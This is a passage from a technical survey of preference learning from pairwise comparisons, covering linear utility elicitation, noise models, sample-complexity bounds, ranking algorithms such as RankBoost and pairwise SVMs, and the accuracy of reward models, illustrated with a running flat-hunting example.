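Suppose the flat-hunter likes all three features, and the weights q, c and b for quiet, central and balcony add up to 1. Fixing the sum doesn't exclude any preferences, because doubling all the weights leaves every preference the same. The possible weights form a triangle whose corners represent people who care about only one feature. Each answer cuts the triangle along a line and rules out one side. In the last question, balconies vary in size, and a half-size balcony adds b/2.

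| Question | Answer | What it implies | Share of the triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q or C? | Q | q > c | 1/2 |
| C or B? | C | c > b | 1/6 |
| Q or CB? | CB | q < c + b | 1/24 |
| Q or a central flat with a half-size balcony? | Q | q > c + b/2 | 1/56 |

The first three answers determine the ranking of the eight flats as QCB, QC, QB, CB, Q, C, B, 0, but leave the weights much less certain. The weights (0.338, 0.332, 0.33) and (0.49, 0.48, 0.03) both fit, although a balcony is worth eleven times as much in the first as in the second. Further questions about the eight flats cannot distinguish these two sets of weights. The question about the half-size balcony has a new difference vector, (1, −1, −½), and its answer narrows q to between 0.43 and 0.5, c to between 0.25 and 0.5, and b to below 0.29.

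The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with all the answers. Several methods for surveying consumers track it explicitly. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes earlier work that chooses each question based on the shape of the remaining region, including a 2013 method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows for a limited number of wrong answers.

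### Learning from random pairs without noise

If the person always answers according to the weights, a number of random comparisons of order

(m + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough to predict new answers with error at most ε, and no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* proved that the support vector machine, a standard algorithm that chooses the separating surface farthest from the nearest examples, reaches this rate without the extra factor of log(1/ε) in the general bound for consistent learners. This settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised in 1974.

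Each answer is a linear inequality in the weights, so linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time. These weights always give a transitive ranking, whereas the majority votes that reach the optimal rate for general classes may not.

### Two ways to measure error

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) ask in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* when this kind of learning remains possible if answers are noisy or the goal is to find the weights themselves. They assume that the features φ are known and scaled to between 0 and 1, and that the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. Answers follow a random utility model in which the person prefers x to y with probability F(w · (φ(x) − φ(y))), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the random disturbances to the two utilities. A logistic F gives the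 Bradley–Terry model and a normal F gives Thurstone's.

Their definition of PAC learning from pairwise comparisons is the usual one, except that the answers contain noise from a given distribution and the learner returns a utility function û. Learning is efficient if the number of comparisons the learner needs is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and m.

The definition leaves the measure of error open, and Ge and colleagues use two:

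- The prediction error e₁ is the probability that û and the true utility u order a random pair differently.
- The estimation error e₂ is the distance between the estimated and true weights, usually the squared Euclidean distance.

The two sets of weights that fit the first three answers above have zero prediction error relative to each other on the eight flats, but the squared distance between them is 0.135.

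Without noise, linear utilities are efficiently learnable under e₁, by the halfspace result. Noise changes this because e₁ compares û with the true utility, but the training data come from the disturbed utility.

### Noise and near-ties

Ge and colleagues prove that linear utilities are not efficiently learnable under e₁ if F is continuous at zero, as it is in both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Continuity means that the person's answer approaches a coin toss as the two utilities approach each other. The proof uses a distribution that always produces the same pair, with a utility difference so small that the person gives the true answer with probability only slightly above one half. The learner has to find out which answer is more likely, and the number of samples this takes grows exponentially in 1/ε if the margin above one half shrinks exponentially. Since that margin can be arbitrarily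 small, no fixed sample size is enough.

For example, suppose that quiet has weight 0.501, central has weight 0.499 and every question compares Q with C. In the Bradley–Terry model, the person chooses Q with probability 0.5005. A learner needs about 2.7 million answers to identify Q as the preferred option with 95 per cent confidence. If it predicts C instead, its prediction error is 1, the maximum.

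This result depends on counting a mistake about a near-tie as a full error. If the goal is to predict the person's next answer, a learner that wrongly expects C is wrong 50.05 per cent of the time, and one that knows the true weights is wrong 49.95 per cent of the time, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. In general, if the more likely answer has probability ½ + t, predicting the other one adds only 2t to the error rate. A person who receives the wrong flat also loses little, since the two have almost the same utility.

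A polynomial number of comparisons is therefore still enough to predict noisy answers almost as well as possible, for every distribution of pairs. The true weights give the more likely answer for each pair, so no predictor can do better than they do. The task is then agnostic learning of halfspaces. Ben-David and colleagues note that the optimal sample size for this is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and a learner reaches it by choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample. This size is polynomial because the VC dimension d is at most m. The computation may not be polynomial, because finding the best halfspace for noisy data is hard in general.

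A learner that predicts noisy answers well also predicts true preferences well if near-ties are rare. Suppose that its error on noisy answers is within 0.001 of the minimum, and that the more likely answer has a probability below 0.55 for only 2 per cent of pairs. Each mistake on one of the other pairs raises the noisy error on that pair by at least 0.1, so these mistakes can affect at most 1 per cent of all pairs. The learner's prediction error e₁ is then at most 3 per cent, even if it gets every near-tie wrong.

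The Tsybakov noise condition turns this requirement into a formula. Let η be the probability that the person gives the wrong answer for a pair. The condition requires that, for every t between 0 and ½,

Pr(η ≥ ½ − t) ≤ A t^(α/(1−α)),

for some constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1. With α = ½, for instance, the share of pairs whose answers are within t of a coin toss is at most At. A larger α means fewer near-ties among the pairs.

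Ge and colleagues show that linear utilities are efficiently learnable under e₁ if the distribution of pairs is "well-behaved" and the inverse of F has a polynomial bound, as it does in both standard models. Roughly, a distribution is well-behaved if every three-dimensional projection of it has a density that is not too high anywhere, not too low near the origin, and shrinks exponentially in the tails. These conditions imply the Tsybakov condition. The learning algorithm comes from *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020), which also shows that every log-concave distribution, such as the normal, is well-behaved after standardising. The algorithm's sample size is polynomial for fixed α, but the exponent grows like 1/α, so it needs many more comparisons when near-ties are common. The result does not apply to the eight flats, because yes-or-no features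 have no density.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, found the same dependence on near-ties in an experiment with 16 items. They compared learning from the original scores with learning from evenly spaced scores in the same order. Even spacing increased the smallest gaps and improved accuracy, especially with few comparisons. Most of the improvement came from the pairs that had been closest together.

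### Finding the weights from random pairs

Under e₂, learning from random pairs can fail even without noise. In the proof by Ge and colleagues, every pair contains one outcome that is better on every feature. Since no weight is negative, the person always prefers that outcome, and the answers carry no information about the weights. The learner cannot distinguish someone who cares only about the first feature from someone who cares only about the second. These two sets of weights are √2 apart, so any estimate has a squared error of at least ½ for one of them.

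This distribution is artificial, but the eight flats have the same problem even when every pair is included, because a whole region of weights gives the same ranking. In slides on the paper, Ge and colleagues give a simpler example, a distribution that repeats a single pair.

Noise of a known form can help here. If the learner knows F, the frequency with which the person chooses x over y reveals the size of the utility difference as well as its sign. Ge and colleagues build on a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) for the Bradley–Terry model, and extend it to other noise distributions that satisfy a condition on the curvature of log F. With n comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ satisfies

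‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. The norm on the left weights errors by Σ, the average of the products of the difference vectors with themselves. An error in a direction in which the compared outcomes never differ does not count. To bound the ordinary distance as well, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ must stay above some positive number, meaning that the pairs differ in every direction.

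Pukdee and colleagues generalise this eigenvalue to a quantity they call connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the test pairs. They trained a linear scoring function on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets used to train language models, and tested all four functions on one of the datasets. The function trained on that dataset was right 82.2 per cent of the time. Of the other three, the one with the highest connectivity reached 78.4 per cent, although it had the smallest score differences. The other two reached 74.0 and 74.8 per cent.

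### Finding the weights with chosen pairs

A learner that can choose its questions does not depend on which pairs it is given. Ge and colleagues cite existing halfspace algorithms for prediction. To estimate the weights, they give an algorithm that repeatedly halves the version space. The weights add up to 1, so they can vary in only m − 1 independent directions. The algorithm takes these directions one at a time and asks about a pair whose difference vector cuts the remaining region in the middle. It stops when each side of the region is at most 2ε/√(m − 1) long, which puts the centre within ε of every point in the region. Without noise, this takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions. For three features and ε = 0.05, ten questions are enough.

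Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that every method needs at least order m log(1/ε) questions. The number of sets of weights that are at least ε apart grows like 1/ε raised to a power proportional to m, and each answer can reduce the number of candidates by only a constant factor. Ge and colleagues' algorithm is therefore close to optimal.

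However, the algorithm must be able to construct the pairs it needs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) explicitly assumes that, for every possible difference vector, some pair of options has approximately that difference. Choosing a question then amounts to choosing a direction. The eight flats offer only 13 directions, so halving soon becomes impossible. With continuous features, the algorithm may generate questions about outcomes that do not exist.

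If answers are noisy, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. When the vote is too close to decide, it treats the true weights as lying near the cut and moves on to the next direction. The number of repetitions is of order log(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)), ignoring a logarithmic factor for the number of questions. For the Bradley–Terry model this is polynomial, but large. With three features and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof gives about 270,000 repetitions of each of the ten questions. One reason is that utilities between 0 and 1 are small compared with standard logistic noise, so even the clearest choice goes the wrong way 27 per cent of the time. The repetitions must also be independent, which is doubtful for a person who remembers the last answer.

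Ge and colleagues' formula does not support their conclusion that choosing pairs needs far fewer noisy answers than random sampling. For small ε, p₀ − ½ is about ε/(4√m), so the number of repetitions for a single question grows like m/ε². The maximum likelihood bound for random pairs also grows like m/ε² for the same distance ε, provided that the pairs differ in every direction. Under noise, their results show that choosing pairs guarantees differences in every direction, but not whether it reduces the number of answers.

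Zilberstein and colleagues tested several methods on simulated people with six features. Without noise, their own method, which combines two ways of shrinking the version space, needed nearly the same number of questions as the algorithm by Ge and colleagues. Asking about random pairs did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. With noise, the algorithm by Ge and colleagues lost the most accuracy, and the combined method had 30 per cent less error.

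They then asked 26 people to compare possible outcomes of a heart transplant system, such as survival rates and the distance that donor hearts travel. Their method needed about 40 questions per person. The estimated weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers to ten further random questions, or 80.0 per cent excluding answers of "too close to call". Some of the errors may come from noise and some from preferences that are not weighted sums. For the 13 people who wrote explanations of their preferences, the weights predicted 82.3 per cent of answers. The best language model method, which used those explanations and was not restricted to a weighted sum, predicted 79.2 per cent. The sample is small, but these results give no evidence that a more flexible model would have predicted better.

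### Comparing sets of items

A weaker assumption is that more of each feature is better, with no restriction on how features combine. This reduces the number only a little. Among flats with exactly half of the N features, none has every feature another has, so the assumption allows any ranking of them. With 20 features there are 184,756 such flats, so the VC dimension is at least 184,755.

Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied assumptions between these extremes. Their outcomes are sets of items, such as bundles of goods, which we can describe with N yes-or-no features. One important class is the submodular functions, for which an item adds less value to a larger set. For example, a balcony may be worth less in a flat that already has a garden.

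For many of these classes, the learner has to ignore close comparisons. A class is learnable with separation α if, with high probability, the learner is wrong on at most a fraction ε of pairs in which one set is worth at least α times as much as the other. The learner receives a random sample of sets and can ask how any two of them compare.

Their algorithm works whenever some power of a weighted sum approximates the value of every set to within a factor α. The weighted sum then ranks two sets correctly if one is worth more than α times as much as the other. It may be wrong about closer pairs, and the learner cannot tell from comparisons which pairs are close, so it cannot simply fit a halfspace to the difference vectors. Instead, it sorts a small random sample of sets, called landmarks. For every two landmarks, it looks for a weighted sum that separates the sets below the lower one from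 those above the higher one. Such a sum always exists if the landmarks are far enough apart. The learner keeps the closest pairs of landmarks for which it finds one and uses their weighted sums to compare new sets.

| Class of value functions | Separation α | Sample size, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions among at most k items | 1 | N^k/ε² |
| Coverage (total value of everything the items cover) | 1 + ε | N³/ε⁵ |
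| Submodular with curvature κ | smaller of √N and 1/(1 − κ) | N/ε³ |
| Submodular | √N | N/ε³ |
| XOS (the highest of several weighted sums) | order √N | N/ε³ |
| Subadditive (a set is worth at most the sum of its parts) | √N log N | N/ε³ |

The curvature κ measures how far a submodular function is from a weighted sum, which has κ = 0. At κ = 0.2, the separation is 1.25. With 100 items and no limit on curvature, the separation is 10, so the guarantee covers only pairs in which one bundle is worth at least ten times as much as the other.

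Balcan and colleagues prove that much better guarantees are impossible for the broader classes. No learner with a polynomial-size sample can achieve a separation much below N^(1/3) for submodular functions or √N for XOS functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof for submodular functions uses a very large family of sets, each of which can have a high or low value independently of the others, so the values of the sets in the sample give no information about the rest.

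### Learning a social welfare function

The features can also be the utilities of different people. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, consider a policy maker who chooses between policies that affect d individuals. The learner knows how much each policy benefits each person, and tries to infer how the policy maker combines these benefits. The candidates are the weighted power means,

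M(u) = (w₁u₁^p + … + w_du_d^p)^(1/p),

where u₁, …, u_d are the individuals' utilities and the weights add up to 1. At p = 1 this is a weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as p approaches −∞ it becomes the utility of the worst-off person, so a lower p gives more importance to equality.

Suppose two people have equal weights, and one policy gives them utilities of 9 and 1 while another gives each of them 4. The two policies have equal power means at p = ½, so choosing the first shows that p is above ½, and choosing the second shows that it is below.

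If the weights are known, only p is unknown, and the VC dimension is of order log d. As p varies, the preference between two policies can change direction at most about 2d times. With k pairs of policies, these changes divide the possible values of p into at most about 2dk intervals, and within each interval all k preferences stay the same. Shattering k pairs requires 2^k different patterns of preferences, so k can be at most of order log d. Pardeshi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, which they found surprising for a class with a single unknown number. If the weights are also unknown, the VC dimension is below 8(d log₂ d + 1). It is at least d − 1, since fixing p = 1 gives the linear utilities with non-negative weights.

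Pardeshi and colleagues also prove that the policy maker's true preferences remain learnable if each answer is wrong with the same probability ρ < ½. The required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 for ρ = 0.25. This does not conflict with the impossibility result by Ge and colleagues, because here near-ties are no noisier than other pairs. For logistic noise, which makes answers to near-ties almost random, Pardeshi and colleagues instead bound the learner's error in predicting the probabilities of the answers.

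Finding the best fit is harder than for linear utilities, because there may be other local optima. Their algorithm tries a range of values for p and adjusts the weights by gradient descent for each. They tested it on utility functions that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people involved in distributing donated food, and they simulated the policy maker's choices. More comparisons and less noise brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones. The estimates of p were less stable when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, possibly because changes in a negative p have less effect on the choices.

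## How do machine-learning methods turn comparisons into a ranking?

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguish two ways to turn comparisons into a ranking. A score-based method learns a utility function and sorts the outcomes by their scores. A relation-based method directly predicts which outcome in each pair is preferred. These predictions may not be transitive, so the program must then look for an order that agrees with them as far as possible.

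Ranking by scores takes less computation. For 1,024 flats, it requires 1,024 scores and a sort, whereas a relation-based method may have to make 523,776 predictions, one for each pair, before it can build an order.

### Learning a score

Finding scores that put as many training pairs as possible in the right order is NP-hard, even when the score is a weighted sum of features (Joachims, 2002, *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*). Practical methods therefore minimize a loss instead of the number of errors. The loss depends on the gap s(x) − s(y), where s is the score, x is the outcome the person chose and y is the one they rejected. It is high when the gap is negative and falls as the gap grows.

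Suppose the flat-hunter chooses CB over Q, and the learner's current weights are 1 for quiet, 0.3 for central and 0.2 for a balcony. Q scores 1 and CB scores 0.5, so the gap is −0.5 and the learner ranks the pair in the wrong order.

**Pairwise support vector machine.** Joachims developed this method to improve search results using the links that people click. If someone clicks the first, third and seventh links, the method infers that they prefer the third to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. It then chooses the weights w that minimise

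½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − w · (φ(x) − φ(y))),

where the sum runs over the training pairs and C sets the importance of fitting them relative to keeping the weights small. A pair adds nothing to the sum once its gap reaches 1. The problem has no local optima, and it is the same as training an ordinary support vector machine on the difference vectors.

Joachims's program fits all the pairs together, but a single gradient step on one pair shows that pair's influence. With C = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the step shrinks every weight by a tenth, then subtracts 0.1 from the weight for quiet and adds 0.1 to the weights for central and balcony. The new weights are 0.80 for quiet, 0.37 for central and 0.28 for balcony, and the gap narrows from −0.5 to −0.15.

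**RankBoost.** Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003), in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*, build the score from simple rules called weak rankings. One such rule gives 1 to quiet flats and 0 to the rest. The final score H(x) is a weighted sum of the rules, and the algorithm adds one rule per round to reduce

Σ D(x, y) e^(−(H(x) − H(y))),

where the starting weights D(x, y) of the training pairs add up to 1. Each misordered pair contributes at least its own weight, so this sum is never less than the weighted share of misordered pairs.

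RankBoost gives a pair more weight in the next round if the current rule orders it wrongly. For example, suppose there are four comparisons, Q ≻ C, Q ≻ B, Q ≻ 0 and CB ≻ Q, each with weight ¼. The rule "quiet" orders the first three correctly and the last one wrongly. Its weight in the score is half the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect weight, or ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of CB ≻ Q by e^0.55 and the other weights by e^(−0.55), and rescales them to add up to 1. The weight of CB ≻ Q rises from ¼ to ½, and the others fall to ⅙. The next round therefore favours a rule that puts CB above Q, such as "central". That rule also gets a weight of 0.55, which leaves CB and Q tied, so further rounds are necessary.

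Freund and colleagues used RankBoost to combine 16 ways of searching for researchers' homepages, and tested it on 210 searches. RankBoost placed the right page at position 4.4 on average, compared with 5.3 for the single method that most often put it in the top ten. However, RankBoost put the right page first in only 102 searches, compared with 117 for the single method that did so most often. RankBoost is trained to reduce misordered pairs, and a loss that counts such pairs gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

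**Neural reward model.** A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human choices between two responses to the same prompt, and then use its scores to train the language model. The standard objective is to minimise

−Σ ln σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where r is the network's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This amounts to maximum likelihood estimation in the Bradley–Terry model, with a network in place of a weighted sum.

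For comparison, let r be the same weighted sum of flat features as before. At a gap of −0.5, the model gives the flat-hunter's choice a probability of 0.38. The gradient is proportional to the difference between 1 and this probability, which is 0.62, so a step of size 0.1 changes each weight by 0.062. The new weights are 0.94, 0.36 and 0.26, and the gap narrows to −0.31. In a neural network, the same step adjusts all the parameters that affect the two scores, so it also changes the scores of other responses.

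The losses differ most on pairs that the scores put far in the wrong order. At a gap of −3, the slope of the loss is 1 in size for the support vector machine, 0.95 for the reward model and 20 for RankBoost, so one mistaken answer can influence RankBoost far more than the other two.

### Learning the relation, then finding an order

In *Learning to Order Things*, Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999) learn a function PREF(x, y) between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means x should rank above y, and ½ means no recommendation. The function is a weighted average of the preferences given by K "ranking experts", such as search engines. After each round of feedback, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by β^loss, where the loss is the expert's error rate on the user's comparisons and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = ½, the combined function's total loss over all rounds is at most 1.39 times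 that of the best expert, plus 2 ln K.

Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the order that agrees best with PREF is NP-complete, even when every expert sorts outcomes into just three levels. They propose a greedy algorithm instead:

1. For each outcome x, add up PREF(x, y) − PREF(y, x) over all the other outcomes y. The total is the potential of x.
2. Put the outcome with the highest potential at the top of the ranking and remove it.
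3. Recalculate the potentials of the remaining outcomes and repeat.

Suppose PREF(Q, C) = 0.9, PREF(C, B) = 0.8 and PREF(B, Q) = 0.6, so the preferences form a cycle. Suppose also that all three flats beat 0 with certainty. The value for each reversed pair is 1 minus the value given.

| Round | Q | C | B | 0 | Placed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.0 | Q |
| 2 | – | 1.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 | C |
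| 3 | – | – | 1.0 | −1.0 | B |

The result is Q, C, B, 0, which contradicts only the weakest prediction in the cycle.

The greedy order always achieves at least half the agreement of the best order. The potentials in each round add up to zero, so the highest is never negative. Placing that outcome next therefore agrees with at least as much preference weight as it contradicts. Each pair is settled in exactly one round, so the final order agrees with at least half of the total weight, and the best order can agree with at most the total.

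This guarantee is weak, because for any order, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half the weight. The guarantee also bounds agreement rather than error, so if the best order contradicts 1 per cent of the weight, the greedy order may still contradict close to 50 per cent. Cohen and colleagues give an example of this kind that contains no cycle.

Their improved version avoids such failures by first finding groups of outcomes linked by cycles. In the example above, Q, C and B form one group and 0 forms another. Every best order agrees with the predictions between groups, so the algorithm uses those predictions to rank the groups and applies the greedy method only within each one. For groups of up to about five outcomes, it can try every order instead. On random preferences over nine or fewer items, the improved algorithm came within about 5 per cent of the best possible agreement,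 much better than the guarantee.

The ordering problem is easy when each expert only divides the outcomes into two levels. Cohen and colleagues show that sorting the outcomes by their weighted number of votes then gives the best order. RankBoost's final score is a weighted vote of this kind when its rules are yes-or-no and their weights are positive, so the score-based and relation-based methods then produce the same ranking.

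### What happens to cycles

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because the score differences around it add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. An example is the person who prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. If each box has its own score and there is one answer per pair, all three training objectives are lowest when the scores are equal. The learner then predicts a tie for every pair, although ranking the boxes 1, 2, 3 would get two of the three answers right.

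A relation-based learner can predict all three answers correctly. The error appears only when it has to produce an order, and a program that only needs to predict choices can skip that step. But a classifier that allows every possible cycle cannot infer anything about one pair from the answers to others, as the VC dimensions for tournaments showed. To make such inferences without transitivity, the learner needs another kind of restriction, such as a small number of experts.

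### Many pairs from few outcomes

The sample bounds so far assumed that each pair is drawn independently. But researchers often collect a set of outcomes, find out how good each one is, and form every possible pair. These pairs are not independent, because many of them share an outcome. In a ranking of ten cars, each car appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so an unusual car affects nine examples. Freund and colleagues point out that if a training set pairs one bad item with one good item, and another bad item with another good item, it also pairs each bad item with the other good item. Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005) warn in *Generalization Error Bounds for the Area Under the ROC curve* that error bounds for classification therefore do not carry over to the accuracy of rankings of good and bad items.

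The remedy is to count outcomes instead of pairs. With n outcomes, one can form at most ⌊n/2⌋ pairs that have no outcome in common, and these pairs are independent if the outcomes are. The error rate over all pairs equals the average error rate over every way of dividing the outcomes into disjoint pairs. A standard bound for ⌊n/2⌋ independent examples therefore also holds for the full set. For a single fixed ranking rule, the probability that its error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most

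2e^(−2⌊n/2⌋ε²).

A thousand outcomes form 499,500 pairs, but the margin of error should be calculated from only 500 pairs, which gives 6 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Treating all 499,500 pairs as independent would give a margin of 0.2 points.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis extend this argument to learning in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. If the class of ranking rules has VC dimension V, the rule with the fewest errors on the sample has an error rate within order √(V/n) of the best in the class, where n is the number of outcomes. They obtain the same bound for a learner that uses only ⌊n/2⌋ disjoint pairs. But using all the pairs makes the estimated error rate less variable, and they prove that it leads to faster learning under certain conditions on the noise.

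The effective sample can be smaller still in bipartite ranking, where each outcome is either good or bad and the learner tries to rank the good ones higher. With m good and n bad outcomes, there are mn pairs, but *Learnability of Bipartite Ranking Functions* (Agarwal and Roth, 2005) uses a bound that depends on mn/(m + n). For 10 good and 990 bad outcomes, that is 9.9, although there are 9,900 pairs. Collecting more bad outcomes would barely help, because mn/(m + n) is always less than the number of good ones.

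### The rank dimension

Agarwal and Roth also looked for a counterpart to the VC dimension for bipartite ranking. There are 2^r ways to choose a winner from each of r pairs of outcomes. A class of scoring functions rank-shatters the pairs if, for each of these ways, some function in the class scores every winner above every loser. The rank dimension is the largest r for which the class rank-shatters some set of r pairs.

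Ordinary shattering only requires each winner to beat the loser in its own pair. For the class of all rankings of the eight flats, the VC dimension is 7 and the rank dimension is 4. Rank-shattered pairs must be disjoint, because if two pairs shared a flat, we could choose it as the winner of one and the loser of the other, and it would have to score above itself. Any set of disjoint pairs can be rank-shattered, since a ranking can put all the winners on top, and eight flats form at most four disjoint pairs. For n outcomes, the rank dimension is ⌊n/2⌋, the same as the number of disjoint pairs in the error bound.

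Agarwal and Roth proved that every learner needs a sample size at least proportional to r/(ε + δ)², where r is the rank dimension of the class. A class is therefore learnable only if its rank dimension is finite. The class of all scoring functions of rent has infinite rank dimension, so it is not learnable. The result applies to agnostic learning, in which there may be no function in the class that separates good from bad perfectly. If there is one, the task is equivalent to ordinary PAC classification with a threshold on the score. Agarwal and Roth left open whether a finite rank dimension is also sufficient for learnability.

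Bipartite rankings based on weighted sums of real-valued features are learnable both when perfect separation is possible and in the agnostic setting, where it may not be. Linear programming finds suitable weights efficiently in the first case, but no efficient learner exists for the agnostic setting unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

### Accuracy on real preferences

Qomariyah and Kazakov (2017), in *Learning Binary Preference Relations*, compared statistical and rule-based learners on two sets of human preferences. In the first, 60 people in the United States compared ten cars described by body type, transmission, fuel consumption and engine size. In the second, 60 people from a larger survey ranked ten kinds of sushi described by seven features. Each person's preferences gave 45 pairs, and the researchers added the reverse of each pair as a negative example.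 They then trained a separate model for each person on nine-tenths of the examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different test examples.

| Learner | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 83.2% | 76.0% |
| Decision tree | 74.7% | 80.9% |
| Aleph (learns logical rules) | 72.9% | 77.9% |

Neither approach was better on both datasets. The rules had the advantage of being readable. One of Aleph's rules, for example, was that any SUV is better than any sedan.

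These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because every item in a test pair also appeared in training and transitivity alone settles most of the missing comparisons. In a ranking of ten items, only nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours, whose order cannot be deduced from the other pairs. A learner trained on nine-tenths of the pairs could ignore the features, deduce what it could and guess the rest, and it would be right on about 88 per cent of the missing pairs. This applies directly to the sushi data, which came from complete rankings. Such a learner could not rank an eleventh kind of sushi, whereas a model based on features could, but the experiment did not test that ability.

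Reward models have the harder task of scoring new responses. *DualEval* (2026) compared the scores of two reward models with human choices between pairs of language-model responses, excluding ties.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

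Over all 891 pairs, the proprietary model agreed with people about 75 per cent of the time and the public one about 62 per cent. Because there are only 195 coding pairs, the public model's result on them has a margin of error of about 7 points and is barely distinguishable from guessing. If some of the pairs were also in a model's training data, its accuracy on new pairs would be lower than these figures.

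A reward model can also agree with people in general but be wrong about what particular people prefer. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, argue that most tests of reward models assume a single universal preference. They built a test of 1,097 cases in which the right response depends on what the user prefers, and ran 24 reward models on it. The best model picked the right response from a set of candidates 49.27 per cent of the time. This figure is not comparable with the pairwise figures, because choosing from a larger set is harder.

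## What happens when the answers are noisy or contradictory?

People's answers can contradict each other for several reasons. A person may make a mistake, such as misreading a question. Two options may be almost equally good, so small influences decide the answer. Or the contradiction may be real, either because one person's preferences are cyclic or because the data combine people who disagree. A learner that can ask the same questions many times can often distinguish these cases by how often each option is chosen.

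| Source of the answers | P(Q ≻ C) | P(C ≻ B) | P(Q ≻ B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking Q ≻ C ≻ B, with slips on 10 per cent of answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bradley–Terry scores of 2 for Q, 1.8 for C and 0 for B | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Equal numbers of people with the rankings Q ≻ C ≻ B, C ≻ B ≻ Q and B ≻ Q ≻ C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One person with a stable cycle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the second row fits the Bradley–Terry model, and no scores s can produce the probabilities in the first or third. Under the model, the odds of choosing x over y are e^(s(x) − s(y)), so the odds for Q over B must equal the odds for Q over C times the odds for C over B. In the first row, both of those are 9 to 1, so the odds for Q over B would have to be 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988, but the true probability is 0.90. In the third row, the odds for Q over B would have to be 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80,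 but the true probability is 0.33.

The last two rows both contain cycles, but the probabilities of the answers Q ≻ C, C ≻ B and B ≻ Q add up to 2 in the third row and 3 in the fourth. A ranking can agree with at most two of these answers, so in any mixture of people with rankings, the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If slips are equally common on all pairs, a sum above 2 therefore means that someone's own preferences are cyclic.

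### Degrees of transitivity

Several weaker conditions restrict choice probabilities without assuming scores. They apply to any three outcomes x, y and z for which the person chooses x over y, and y over z, at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out three versions of stochastic transitivity. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues add a stochastic triangle inequality in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017). The last column of the table assumes that the person chooses Q over C with probability 0.7 and C over B with probability 0.6.

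| Condition | Requirement for P(x ≻ z) | Possible values of P(Q ≻ B) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least ½ | 0.5 to 1 |
| Medium transitivity | At least the smaller of P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z) | 0.6 to 1 |
| Strong transitivity | At least the larger of the two | 0.7 to 1 |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | As above, and its excess over ½ is at most the sum of the other two excesses | 0.7 to 0.8 |
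| Bradley–Terry | The odds multiply | 0.78 |

Weak transitivity is enough for a ranking to exist, because it makes the relation "chosen at least half the time" transitive. Medium transitivity is also called moderate transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* uses a slightly stricter version, in which P(x ≻ z) must exceed the smaller of P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z) unless all three probabilities are equal.

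Strong transitivity holds in every random utility model whose disturbances are independent and have the same distribution, but it is a demanding assumption. Suppose the flat-hunter finds Q and CB equally good and chooses each half the time. They choose QC over Q 99 per cent of the time, because it is the same flat in a better location. Strong transitivity then requires them to choose QC over CB at least 99 per cent of the time. But that choice still involves giving up a balcony for quiet, so 80 per cent would be unsurprising, and medium transitivity allows this.

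### How many repeats settle one pair

If answers vary independently, a learner can repeat a question and take the majority answer. Let γ be the margin, the amount by which the probability of the more likely answer exceeds ½. By Hoeffding's inequality,

(1/(2γ²)) ln(2/δ)

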